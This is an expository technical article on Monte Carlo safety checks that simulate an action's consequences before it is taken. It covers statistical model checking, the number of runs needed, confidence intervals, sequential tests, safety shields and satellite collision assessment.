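# Monte Carlo safety checks: simulating an action's consequences before it is taken

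## How a simulated safety check works

A Monte Carlo safety check vets an action before an automated system carries it out. A computer simulates many possible futures that begin with the proposed action, counts how many reach a state the system must not enter, and blocks the action if the share is too high. "Monte Carlo" refers to methods that estimate a quantity by random sampling. Researchers and engineers have built such checks, or similar ones, for satellites, robots, road vehicles, game-playing programs and software agents based on language models. Sampling is useful in these fields because the future is uncertain and there are usually too many possible outcomes for a computer to examine one by one.

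### The parts of the check

A *state* is a description of the system and its surroundings at one moment, detailed enough to predict what can happen next. A drone's state might include its position, speed, battery charge and the wind. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. The *simulator* generates the next state from the current state and action. It can be a set of physical equations, an emulator or a model learned from data. It normally includes randomness, so two runs from the same state can end differently. Each run produces a *trajectory*, which is one possible sequence of states, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in that trajectory.

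The *forbidden region* is the set of states the system must not enter, such as those in which the drone touches a building. The *violation probability* is the chance that a trajectory starting with the proposed action enters that region within the horizon. The check also requires a *threshold*, the highest violation probability the operator will accept, and a *backup policy*, a cautious rule that takes over when the proposed action fails the check.

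The proposed action fills only the first step of each trajectory, so the checker needs a policy to choose the later actions. Without one, those choices have no probabilities, unlike chance events such as a gust of wind. For this reason, Legay and Delahaye (2010) warn in *Statistical Model Checking*, a short survey of the field the check comes from, that sampling does not work on models that mix chance with choices that no rule governs. Once a policy makes every later choice, only chance remains, and a violation has a definite probability.

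The randomness in the simulations can represent wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other people. In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025), it represents uncertainty about the physical parameters of the robot's surroundings. The controller has only a probability distribution over these parameters, so the filter evaluates the proposed action under many possible values before the real arm moves.

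The horizon matters because danger usually begins well before the forbidden region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, while it still has room to stop. A checker that looked only one step ahead would not reject an action until the car was about to go over, when braking could no longer save it.

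### The loop

With these parts in place, the check is short:

1. Start from the current state and fix the proposed action as the first step.
2. Run the simulator to the horizon, with the policy choosing each later action.
3. Mark the trajectory 1 if it entered the forbidden region at any step, and 0 if it did not.
4. Do this N times, add up the marks and divide by N. The result is the estimated violation probability.
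5. If the estimate is no higher than the threshold, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise let the backup policy choose.

After the system has acted, it observes its new state and the loop starts again.

Goodall and Belardinelli describe almost exactly this procedure for programs that play Atari video games in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They count safe futures instead of bad ones, which is equivalent, and add a margin for sampling error. In their experiments, they accepted a violation probability of up to 10% but allowed for the estimate to be wrong by up to 9 percentage points. An action therefore passed only if at least 99% of 512 simulated futures stayed safe, so at most five could be bad.

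The backup policy can be very simple. A car, for example, could simply brake. Goodall and Belardinelli had no such rule for their games, so they trained a second policy to avoid violations and ignore the score. Their loop does not simulate the replacement action before using it, so the protection depends on how well the second policy avoids violations. For software, the replacement can be a different kind of response. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for agents built on language models, lets the developer choose between halting the agent, alerting a human and calling a planner to steer the agent back to safety.

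### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a robot is walking along a path three cells from a ledge. At each step it slips one cell towards the ledge with probability 0.2, and otherwise keeps its distance. On the third slip it falls off. The proposed action is the next step along the path, the policy is to keep walking, and the horizon is five steps.

This case is small enough to solve exactly. Five steps allow 32 patterns of slipping and not slipping, and the robot falls in those with at least three slips. Ten patterns have three slips, five have four, and one has five, so the violation probability is

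10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.0579,

or 5.79%. With a threshold of 5%, the right decision is to block the step.

Suppose a checker estimates the same probability from 20 simulations. Each simulated robot stays on the path with probability 0.9421, so the probability that all 20 do is 0.9421²⁰, or about 0.30. In that case the checker estimates the risk at zero and approves the step. In another 37% of checks, exactly one robot falls, and the checker estimates the risk at 5% and again approves the step. It therefore approves an action it should block about two times in three. This happens even with a perfect simulator and no bugs, because 20 runs are too few to tell 5.79% from 5%. The error shrinks only as the number of runs grows.

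The violation probability also depends heavily on the horizon, the number of steps simulated. It is 32% over ten steps but zero over two, because a violation takes three slips and each step allows at most one. A careless choice of horizon can cause a larger error than running too few simulations.

### Three kinds of claim

Somebody who reports the result of such a check may be making any of three claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

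The weakest is a bare estimate, which puts the risk at zero if there are no falls in 20 runs. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a robot controller that works this way. The robot's policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. At one early point in a task, the controller compares the policy's action with up to two alternatives, simulates four continuations of each, and picks the candidate that most often completes the task safely. Four runs can only give a score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. On the ledge, four runs would show no fall 79% of the time. Four runs may be enough for choosing between candidates, especially as the controller enforces separate hard safety constraints throughout, but they give very little information about how safe the chosen action is.

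A statistical guarantee attaches an error bound to the estimate. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) require the procedure to return an interval of limited width. Over many repetitions of the sampling, the interval must contain the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence level, typically 95%. Any single interval may still be wrong. For no falls in 20 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval, one of the methods they recommend, ranges from 0 to 16.8%, which includes the true probability of 5.79%. A checker that requires an upper end below 5% would correctly block the step.

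A stated 95% confidence is only as reliable as the formula used to compute the interval. The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks use, runs from 0 to 0 when no run shows a fall, as if 20 simulations were enough to rule one out. Budde and colleagues class it as unsound, and they found that many existing tools rely on it or similar approximations and so give wrong results more often than their stated confidence level allows.

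A formal guarantee involves no sampling error. The 5.79% above is an example, because the sum covers every pattern of slips the model allows, so the modelled risk is certainly below 6%. Verification researchers obtain such guarantees for much larger models by exhaustive computation or proof. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their sampling method gives up these strict formal guarantees.

All three claims are about a model. If the real path is more slippery than the simulated one and the robot slips with probability 0.3, its true risk over five steps is 16.3%. The exact calculation would still give 5.79%, and running a million simulations would only bring the estimate closer to 5.79%. Even the strongest proofs depend on the model in the same way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview by researchers who build formally verified safety components, acknowledges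 that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, nothing will stop the system from entering it.

### Origin in statistical model checking

The counting procedure comes from model checking, the branch of computer science that tests whether a model of a system has a stated property. For a system with randomness, the property might be that a network delivers a message within ten seconds with probability at least 0.99. The standard approach computes such probabilities numerically from the model's states and transitions. It is highly accurate, but every added component multiplies the number of states (a problem called state-space explosion), and the computation soon becomes too large.

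Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, replaced the exhaustive computation with sampled runs. Their procedure requires only a way to generate runs of the system. It can give a wrong answer, but it separately bounds the probability of rejecting a property that holds and the probability of accepting one that does not. In a safety check, these errors correspond to blocking an acceptable action and allowing a dangerous one, and an operator will normally want the second to be much rarer.

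They also used an "indifference region" to handle cases like the ledge example, where the true probability lies very close to the threshold. This is a band on both sides of the threshold within which either answer is acceptable. If the robot's operator does not care about differences of one percentage point, 5.79% falls inside the band around 5%, and approving the step no longer counts as an error. Whether the operator *should* be indifferent to such differences depends on the application and cannot be determined statistically.

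Younes and Simmons drew runs one at a time and stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2005), in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*, fixed the number of runs in advance, marked each 1 or 0 and compared the average with the threshold, which is the same arithmetic as in the loop above. Because no run then depends on the result of another, many processors can share the work. The paper also addresses properties with no time limit. These are hard to check by sampling, because every simulation has to end, and a run that has not yet reached a given state might still have reached it later. Most safety checks avoid the problem by fixing a horizon.

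Sampling and exact computation both remain in use. The model checker PRISM offers both, and the *Statistical Model Checking* section of its manual recommends sampling for very large models on which exact computation is infeasible.

These methods began as tools for analysing a design. A safety check applies the same idea while the system is running, starting from its current state, and must finish before the action is due. Safety checks also moved from enumeration to sampling. An earlier method for Atari games, bounded prescience shielding, had to search every possible path from the current state in the worst case, which already took a lot of computation at a horizon of five steps. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) replaced the full search with a fixed number of sampled trajectories. Its method intervened when the estimated probability of a violation exceeded a threshold.

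### Its place among safety filters

A safety filter monitors a system's actions as it runs and steps in to prevent a failure. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a survey of these filters in robotics, distinguishes two main ways of judging an action. Value-based filters consult a function, usually prepared in advance, that gives the safety of each state. Computing the exact function is practical only for systems with up to about six continuous variables. Rollout-based filters, which include the Monte Carlo check, predict forward from the current state at the moment of decision. Hsu and colleagues are wary of purely probabilistic guarantees where the stakes are high. They consider such guarantees reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, because the worst accidents often begin with events so unlikely that a probabilistic assessment misses them.

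Much of the literature uses *shield* for a component that checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects the learner's choice, and interferes only when safety requires it. They computed the shield in advance with formal methods. Later authors also used the name for versions that sample possible outcomes.

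The backup policy comes from separate, older work in control engineering. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, whose Simplex architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers can trust. Nobody has to verify the complicated controller, as long as the switch to the simpler one happens in time.

Filters that simulate differ in which future they simulate. Goodall and Belardinelli let the ordinary policy continue after the proposed action, so they estimate the risk of carrying on as usual. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) hands control to the backup policy right after the proposed action, so it tests whether a rescue would still be possible. The two filters give opposite results on the ledge. If the robot keeps walking, the risk is 5.79%, so the first filter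 rejects the step. If the robot takes one step and then stands still for good, it can slip at most once and cannot fall, so the second filter approves the step. The second filter would keep approving steps until the robot was one cell from the drop.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes an even more permissive filter. It samples different sequences of control inputs and searches them for a safe one. Finding one is enough to show that a safe option exists, whereas one safe trajectory in the loop described above is almost no evidence that the action is safe.

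A permissive filter can approve every action in a sequence that as a whole exceeds the safety limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example in which the probability of a violation over four steps must stay at or below 10%, and a policy achieves this only if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A shield that calculates risk as if the safest possible behaviour will follow each action approves the risky action the first time, because caution from then on would keep the total within the limit. The shield applies the same rule at the next step and approves the action again, so a system that takes the risk at every step passes every check and still exceeds the limit.

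## How many simulations are needed

Twenty simulations were too few to judge the step along the ledge. The number needed ranges from a few dozen to many millions, depending mainly on how small a risk the operator wants to rule out. It also depends on whether the check must measure the risk or only show that it is below a limit, which is easier.

### When no run shows a violation

Suppose the true violation probability is p. One simulated trajectory then stays out of the forbidden region with probability 1 − p, and N independent ones all stay out with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is large, a long series of clean runs would be remarkable luck. The operator therefore chooses a risk p to rule out and a small number δ, the chance of being fooled by luck, and requires enough clean runs that

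(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

An action with a risk of p or more then passes with probability at most δ, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 5% risk at that confidence takes 59 clean runs, because 0.95⁵⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁹ is just below it. A 1% risk takes 299 runs, a 0.1% risk takes 2,995, and a one-in-a-million risk takes about 3 million. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying software, calculates that a one-in-a-billion risk takes 3 billion clean runs.

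Each tenfold cut in the risk threshold multiplies the number of runs needed by about ten. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer runs: going from 95% to 99% raises the number from 59 to 90 for a 5% risk threshold, and from 299 to 459 for a 1% threshold. The confidence level and the risk threshold are easy to confuse because an operator may quote both as "95%". *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning, sets them separately.

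For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. About 3/p runs are therefore needed for 95% confidence, and N clean runs put the risk below about 3/N at the same confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is common in medicine, where a trial may record no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no events does not prove a treatment harmless. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. After ten clean runs, it gives a limit of 25.9%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

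*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses a rule that lets a software agent act without review after humans have approved ten of its actions. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9% at 95% confidence. The chance that the eleventh action fails is different, and calculating it requires assuming how likely each failure rate was before the trials. If all rates were equally likely, the chance is 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

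Ghosh and André, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, make the same assumption to search incomplete logs of a system's behaviour for safety violations. The probability that the risk exceeds p after K clean trajectories is then (1 − p)^(K+1), almost the same expression as before. They suggest demanding odds of about 100,000 to 1. For a 1% risk this takes 1,145 clean trajectories, and the zero-failure rule with δ set to one in 100,000 takes 1,146. The choice between the two schools of statistics therefore makes little difference to the number of trajectories needed, though it would if the operator had good reason to think some failure rates more likely than others.

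All these figures hold only if the runs are independent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also requires that the trials come from the conditions in which the system will operate. A checker can easily lose independence by accident, for example by drawing one value for the friction of the floor and using it in all 59 runs. If that value doesn't represent a slippery floor, none of the runs will test one, so each run needs its own draw.

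### Allowing a few violations

The zero-failure rule blocks many acceptable actions. An action with a true risk of 1% is well within a 5% limit, yet it has only a 55% chance of completing all 59 runs without a failure. Each unnecessary block hands control to the backup policy, which usually makes the system slower or less useful.

An operator can reduce these blocks by running more simulations and tolerating a violation or two. To allow one violation, N must be large enough that an action with a 5% risk would rarely produce so few:

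0.95^N + N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1) ≤ 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no violations, and the second is the chance of exactly one. The smallest N that works is 93. The same reasoning gives the other rows below, which all use a risk limit of 5% at 95% confidence.

| Runs | Violations allowed | Chance that an action with a 1% risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
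| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

Nuclear engineers use these run counts, which they get from Wilks' formula. They simulate an accident many times with randomly varied inputs and look for a value that at least 95% of outcomes stay below. With 59 runs, they can be 95% confident that the highest result is such a value. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) tested the options for a research reactor by repeating each one 10,000 times on a distribution whose true 95th percentile was known. The limit was on average 41% too high with 59 runs and 21% too high with 153 runs, where the fourth-highest result is used. Hallee recommended 153 runs, compared with 1,200 in the older method, which assumed that the results follow a normal distribution.

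The operator has to choose a row before looking at any results. Suppose the operator runs 59 simulations, sees one violation, and then runs 34 more to try to pass under the 93-run rule, which allows one violation. An action with a 5% risk then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from just under 5% to 7.5%.

### Measuring the risk

Sometimes the operator wants an estimate of the risk itself, for example to compare two actions. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is sufficient whatever the true probability is. To be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, the checker needs

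N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With 18,445 runs (ln 40 / 0.0002, rounded up), the error is at most one percentage point at 95% confidence. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs.

The formula is popular because it is simple and always valid, but it requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues calculated that the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval from the previous section achieves the same precision with at most 9,701 runs. This interval contains every probability that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. To find its upper end, one raises p until a count as low as the observed one becomes too improbable. When the count is zero and only the upper end matters, this calculation gives the zero-failure rule.

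The 9,701 runs are a worst case. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that the interval is widest when exactly half the runs succeed. In a safety check, the share of runs that show a violation is normally near zero, where the interval is much narrower. If about 5% of runs show a violation, fewer than 2,000 are enough for a margin of one percentage point. Hoeffding's margin is the same size wherever the estimate falls, so its disadvantage is greatest when no run shows a violation. To conclude in that case that the risk is below 1%, Hoeffding's inequality needs 14,979 runs and the exact method needs 299.

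Goodall and Belardinelli's shield for Atari games approves an action when at most five of 512 simulated futures contain a violation. With five violations, the risk is below 6.4% at 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, and below about 2% by the exact method. Their own guarantee is looser than either because they simulate with a learned model and reserve half of the permitted error for that model's mistakes. This leaves only half for sampling error, which quadruples the required runs. With their margin of nine percentage points, 95% confidence would take 228 runs on a perfect simulator and 911 on a learned one, so 512 runs are too few for 95% confidence.

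Published advice differs on which confidence interval to use. Meggendorfer and colleagues also list the Wilson score interval with continuity correction as valid, and found it better than Clopper–Pearson when the probability is near one half. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three of them, classify it as unsound because it contains the true value slightly less often than stated when the confidence level is high and the probability is near 0 or 1. Safety checks usually meet both conditions, so Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice. Budde and colleagues also surveyed software for statistical model checking. Of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default, and three of those five used the wasteful Hoeffding formula.

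A fixed margin of one percentage point is too wide for rare events, because it cannot distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. For these events, the error has to be judged relative to the risk. When p is small, the estimate has a standard error of about √(p/N), the same square root that appears in the interval of *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems. Dividing by p gives a relative error of 1/√(Np). Reducing this to 10% requires about 100 violations and therefore about 100/p runs, which is 100,000 for a risk of one in a thousand and 100 million for one in a million. A 95% interval of ±10% is a stricter target than a 10% standard error and takes nearly four times as many runs. Even the 10% standard error takes over thirty times as many runs as showing, with no violations in any run, that the risk is no larger than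 p. Importance sampling, which simulates dangerous events more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards, can reduce the number of runs needed.

An operator who only needs to decide whether the risk is above or below the limit needs more runs the closer the risk is to the limit. If the true risk is half the limit, the same interval excludes the limit after about 8 divided by the limit runs, or roughly 770 for a limit of 1%. For the ledge, a test that distinguishes a risk of 5.79% from 5% and errs at most 5% of the time in either direction needs about 8,800 runs.

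### Stopping early

Most proposed actions are not so borderline, and a fixed number of runs uses as much computation on an obvious case as on a difficult one. The zero-failure rule already saves some work, because the checker can stop at the first violation. An action with a 20% risk is rejected after five runs on average.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more general method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. For a risk limit of 5%, the checker might set an indifference region from 4% to 6%, within which either approving or blocking the action is acceptable. After each run, it calculates the ratio of the probability of the results so far if the risk were 4% to their probability if the risk were 6%. A clean run multiplies this ratio by 0.96/0.94, or about 1.02, and a violation multiplies it by 0.04/0.06, or two thirds. The checker approves the action when the ratio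 reaches 19 and blocks it when the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps the chance of each kind of error at about 5%.

One violation cancels about 19 clean runs, and an action with no violations passes after 140 runs. On average, the test takes about 175 runs if the true risk is 1%, about 50 if it is 20%, and about 1,000 if it is near the 5% limit. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 1,270 runs every time. A single sequential test can run longer than that when the true risk is near the limit, so a checker with a deadline also needs a maximum number of runs. Blocking the action when the maximum is reached adds some unnecessary blocks but no dangerous approvals.

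Wald's test is valid because its calculation accounts for the stopping rule. Many programs instead recompute an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues found that only two of ten tools with a sequential mode used a sound method by default.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the shortcut fails. A 95% interval computed after 100 runs is wrong at most 5% of the time, and so is one computed after 200, but the chance that at least one of them is wrong can be higher than 5%. If the interval is checked indefinitely as runs accumulate, the running estimate will eventually stray so far that the interval excludes the true value. The paper proves this for all the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson. A program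 that uses the interval to decide when to stop may therefore stop when the interval is wrong.

One remedy is to fix in advance the sample sizes at which the checker will examine the results, and to divide the 5% error allowance among those examinations. A robot shield that enlarges its sample in stages needs this kind of correction. Another remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the sampling continues, so the checker can stop at any time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* finds that intervals of this type increase the number of runs by only a small factor.

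Kueffner and colleagues report that their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Their problem is harder than a safety check because the model's probabilities are unknown, and the tool has to estimate each of them while searching for the best policy. A checker with a working simulator and a fixed policy only has to count violations, so it has far fewer unnecessary samples to cut.

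### Why the size of the system does not matter

The formulas above don't include the number of variables in a state, because the checker reduces each trajectory to a single 1 or 0. A drone's state may have twelve variables and a simulated city's thousands, but in both cases the results have the statistics of a biased coin. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) make this argument for robots in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. Their bounds depend on the number of runs, the results and the chosen error rate, and hold for any simulator that produces independent runs from the true distribution.

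One test of the claim used a simulated four-legged robot, the "Ant". Its body had to stay within a certain height range with probability at least 70%, and the test could wrongly accept a control plan at most 20% of the time. With only ten runs per test, a plan passed if no more than one run failed. Each of 20 random plans was tested 1,000 times. Plans that missed the 70% requirement passed less than 20% of the time, as the theory predicts, even though the calculation used no information about the robot's legs, joints or contacts with the ground.

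Methods that cover the whole state space need memory that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 cells per variable has 100⁴, or 10⁸, cells for four variables, which an ordinary computer can store. For ten variables it has 10²⁰ cells, which would take 100 million terabytes at one byte per cell. Goodall and Belardinelli give this growth as their reason for sampling. A simulation visits only the states on its own path, so it needs only enough memory for the current state and a running count, however many other states there are.

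The total computing time for a check is the number of runs multiplied by the horizon and the time per step. With 59 runs, 50 steps and a millisecond per step, a check takes about three seconds on one processor. Because the runs are independent, 59 processors can finish in a twentieth of a second. More processors would not help, because the steps within a run have to be computed in order. Running in parallel can also bias a sequential test. Runs that end early in a violation finish first, so counting results as they arrive will include too many violations at the start. The test should count results in the order in which the runs began.

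Each step takes more computation in a larger system, such as one with ten cars instead of two. But an extra car only adds work, at worst an interaction with every other car, while each extra variable in the grid multiplies the work by 100. It is also harder to build an accurate simulator for a larger system.

### Many decisions

The figures so far are for one decision. A system that checks every action may make thousands of decisions, and the small risks that each check permits add up. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of a 0.5% failure rate per action. Over 1,000 unattended actions, that means five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

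To keep the total risk over 1,000 decisions to at most 1%, the operator can allow each decision a risk of one in 100,000, since 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ is 1%. The total stays within this limit even if the decisions are not independent. The sum may overstate the danger, because the horizons of successive checks overlap and the same future accident can be counted several times. By the zero-failure rule, each decision needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. At 50 steps per run and one millisecond per step, as in the earlier example, that takes more than four hours on one processor, or 15 seconds on a thousand.

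At 95% confidence, each check still has up to a 5% chance of approving an action that exceeds its risk limit, and this could happen at any of the 1,000 checks. If the operator wants 95% confidence that no such action passes in the whole series, the 5% must also be divided among the checks. Each check then gets δ = 0.00005, which raises the requirement to about 990,000 clean runs per decision. Dividing the error allowance only triples the work, because the number of runs depends on the logarithm of δ. The requirement is so large because the risk limit is also divided among the checks. A single decision with a 5% limit would need only 59 clean runs.

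Operators can divide the risk unequally among decisions. If a simple proof shows that 900 of the 1,000 decisions are harmless, the remaining 100 can each have a risk of one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean runs per decision to show. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies a similar idea within a single check. Suppose a proof covers all but a millionth of the possible inputs. To show an overall failure rate below one in a billion, the checker only needs to sample the uncovered part and show a rate below one in a thousand there, which takes about 3,000 clean runs instead of 3 billion. The checker must know the size of that part and be able to draw samples from it.

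### Repeated attempts

The chance of approving an unsafe action can also rise above the error allowance when a system can try again after a rejection. An action with the ledge example's risk of 5.79% passes a 59-run check 3% of the time. If a planner proposes 20 such actions in turn, each with fresh simulations, at least one passes 45% of the time. This doesn't require a planner designed to evade the check, because any program that keeps searching until an action passes will tend to find actions that the checker wrongly approves.

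A bound also becomes less reliable if the checker compares several candidates and picks the one that looks safest. Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies, each with its own simulations and its own upper bound on the risk. Because the policies are identical, the one with the lowest bound is just the one with the luckiest runs. In the worst case, choosing the lowest of m bounds reduces the confidence in it from 1 − δ to (1 − δ)^m. With 95% bounds, that is 36% for 20 candidates and 0.6% for 100.

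Their correction makes each check stricter, with an error rate of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). For m = 20 candidates and an overall error rate of δ = 5%, each check may err only 0.26% of the time, which raises the required number of clean runs from 59 to 117. The chance that at least one of 20 ledge-like actions passes then drops from 45% to about 2%. If the checker tests all candidates against the same random scenarios, their results are no longer independent, and the error rate for each check has to be δ/m instead. In this example, that also requires 117 runs.

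Both versions require the number of candidates in advance, which is unknown when a planner retries until it succeeds. The checker can then give each new candidate a smaller share of the 5% allowance, as Kueffner and colleagues do for repeated looks at the same data. If the i-th candidate gets 1/(i(i + 1)) of the allowance, so that the first gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, the total never exceeds 5%. Ruling out a 5% risk then takes 72 clean runs for the first candidate and 177 for the twentieth. A rejected action that the planner resubmits has to count as a new candidate, because fresh simulations give it another chance to pass by luck.

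## Satellites: checking a manoeuvre against the chance of collision

Collision avoidance in orbit is the case with the best-understood simulator, because satellites and debris follow well-known physical equations. Most of the randomness in a simulation therefore represents tracking errors. A *conjunction* is a predicted close approach between two objects. *Conjunction assessment*, in the broad sense, means finding conjunctions and deciding which ones justify moving a satellite.

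### From screening to manoeuvre

NASA (2026) describes the process in the latest edition of its collision-avoidance handbook. At least once a day, the US military compares a satellite's predicted path with a catalogue of tracked objects and reports any object expected to pass through a safety volume around the satellite. This volume is far larger than the satellite, so most of the reported objects are harmless. Analysts calculate a probability of collision (Pc) for each one. NASA's Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis team (CARA) does this for the agency's uncrewed spacecraft. The handbook recommends acting when Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000, the threshold most of the industry uses. Operators who want to be more cautious can choose 1 in 100,000.

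Analysts define the forbidden region by drawing a sphere around each object and adding the two radii. They count a collision if the centres come closer than this combined radius. They usually check staying on course first, and if that fails the check, the satellite fires its thrusters.

The avoidance manoeuvre then needs its own check, because it can put the satellite in the way of something else. The operator calculates a path that includes the manoeuvre and submits it for a new screening. NASA recommends that the manoeuvre cut Pc to about 3.2 in a million, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, without pushing any other conjunction above 1 in 10,000. If the other object is a working satellite, the two operators have to agree on who moves, because both may be planning manoeuvres that together would create a collision course.

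### Sampling the orbits

NASA's *Appendix N. Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) sets out the Monte Carlo version of the calculation. Tracking data give a best estimate of each object's orbit and a covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors in that estimate are likely to be and how they are related. Each run has three steps:

1. Draw random errors for both objects from their covariance matrices and add them to the best estimates.
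2. Compute both orbits forward in time.
3. Find the closest approach, and record a hit if the distance is less than the combined radius.

The full version samples eight numbers per object: six for its position and velocity, one for air drag and one for sunlight pressure. CARA reports the share of hits with a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval.

Baars, Hall and Casali estimate in *Assessing GEO and LEO Repeating Conjunctions* that measuring a Pc of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20% at 95% confidence takes about a million runs. Showing that the Pc is below that level takes far fewer, about 30,000 if no collision occurs in any of them. Measuring smaller probabilities soon becomes impractical. NASA estimates that confirming a Pc of 1 in 10 million for a conjunction five days ahead would take two years on a 20-processor server.

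CARA computes new paths for every run. Reusing paths would save time, since ten sampled paths for each object can be paired in 100 ways, but the 100 results would not be independent and the usual confidence interval would not hold. A safer way to save time is to start each run at the predicted moment of closest approach and simulate only a short stretch of orbit on either side. This is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the full simulation, and on 373 high-risk conjunctions the results of the two methods differed by a factor of at most about 1.6.

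Analysts can calculate Pc for most conjunctions without sampling. The two objects usually pass each other at more than 10 km per second, so their paths are nearly straight during the encounter. This lets analysts work in the *encounter plane*, which is perpendicular to the relative velocity. The tracking errors form a bell-shaped distribution around the predicted miss, and Pc is the share of that distribution inside a circle with the objects' combined radius. A computer can calculate this in under a millisecond.

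NASA compared this formula with the faster kind of simulation on 63,603 conjunctions. The two disagreed by more than chance would explain in about 1% of cases, and the formula was too low by a factor of 1.5 or more in about 0.26%. Its errors can be very large when the objects pass each other slowly. In one encounter at about 3 metres per second, its Pc was too low by a factor of 330. NASA has since developed more general formulas that handle most such cases, and it now prefers these formulas to routine simulation.

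The full simulation remains useful for pairs of objects that stay close for days and meet repeatedly. Combining the risks of each encounter as if they were independent gives only an upper limit on the total risk. In one such series of four encounters over about five hours, each encounter had a Pc below 1 in 10,000, but the upper limit on their combined risk passed that threshold after the third. A full simulation can show whether the true total is also above the threshold.

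Even this simulator has model error. Air drag affects satellites up to about 1,000 km and depends on solar activity. That activity is hard to forecast, partly because some of it comes from regions of the Sun that have not yet rotated into view. The military enlarges its covariance matrices to allow for the forecast error. This error also shifts the predicted positions of both objects, so their position errors are not fully independent. In a study of 250 conjunctions between objects with significant drag, correcting for the shared error made little difference in just over half of them. It lowered Pc noticeably in about a third and raised it by a factor of 1.5 to 5 in the rest.

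### Probability dilution

A more serious problem remains even when the physics and the covariance matrices are exactly right. Suppose tracking predicts that two objects with a combined radius R of 20 m will miss each other by D = 200 m. Let the position error in the encounter plane be the same in every direction, with standard deviation σ. If σ is much larger than R, then

Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−D² / 2σ²).

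The second column of the table gives Pc for different values of σ. The third gives the chance that tracking of this quality would produce a Pc above 1 in 10,000 if the objects were in fact heading for a direct hit.

| σ | Pc for a predicted miss of 200 m | Chance of flagging a real direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.35 in 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 100 m | 27 in 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 500 m | 7.4 in 10,000 | 87% |
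| 1 km | 2.0 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 2 km | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0% |
| 5 km | 0.08 in 10,000 | 0% |

Pc is low when tracking is precise enough to show that the objects will miss. It rises as σ grows, because the data become more compatible with a hit, and peaks at 37 in 10,000 when σ is about 141 m. Beyond that, Pc falls because the distribution spreads so widely that less and less of it lies inside the 20 m circle. This effect is called *probability dilution*. At σ = 5 km, Pc is 8 in a million and the satellite passes the check. At 8 km, the satellite would meet NASA's target for a completed avoidance manoeuvre without having moved.

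Running more simulations does not help, because it only brings the estimate closer to 8 in a million. The simulation reflects what the analyst knows about the orbits, which here is very little.

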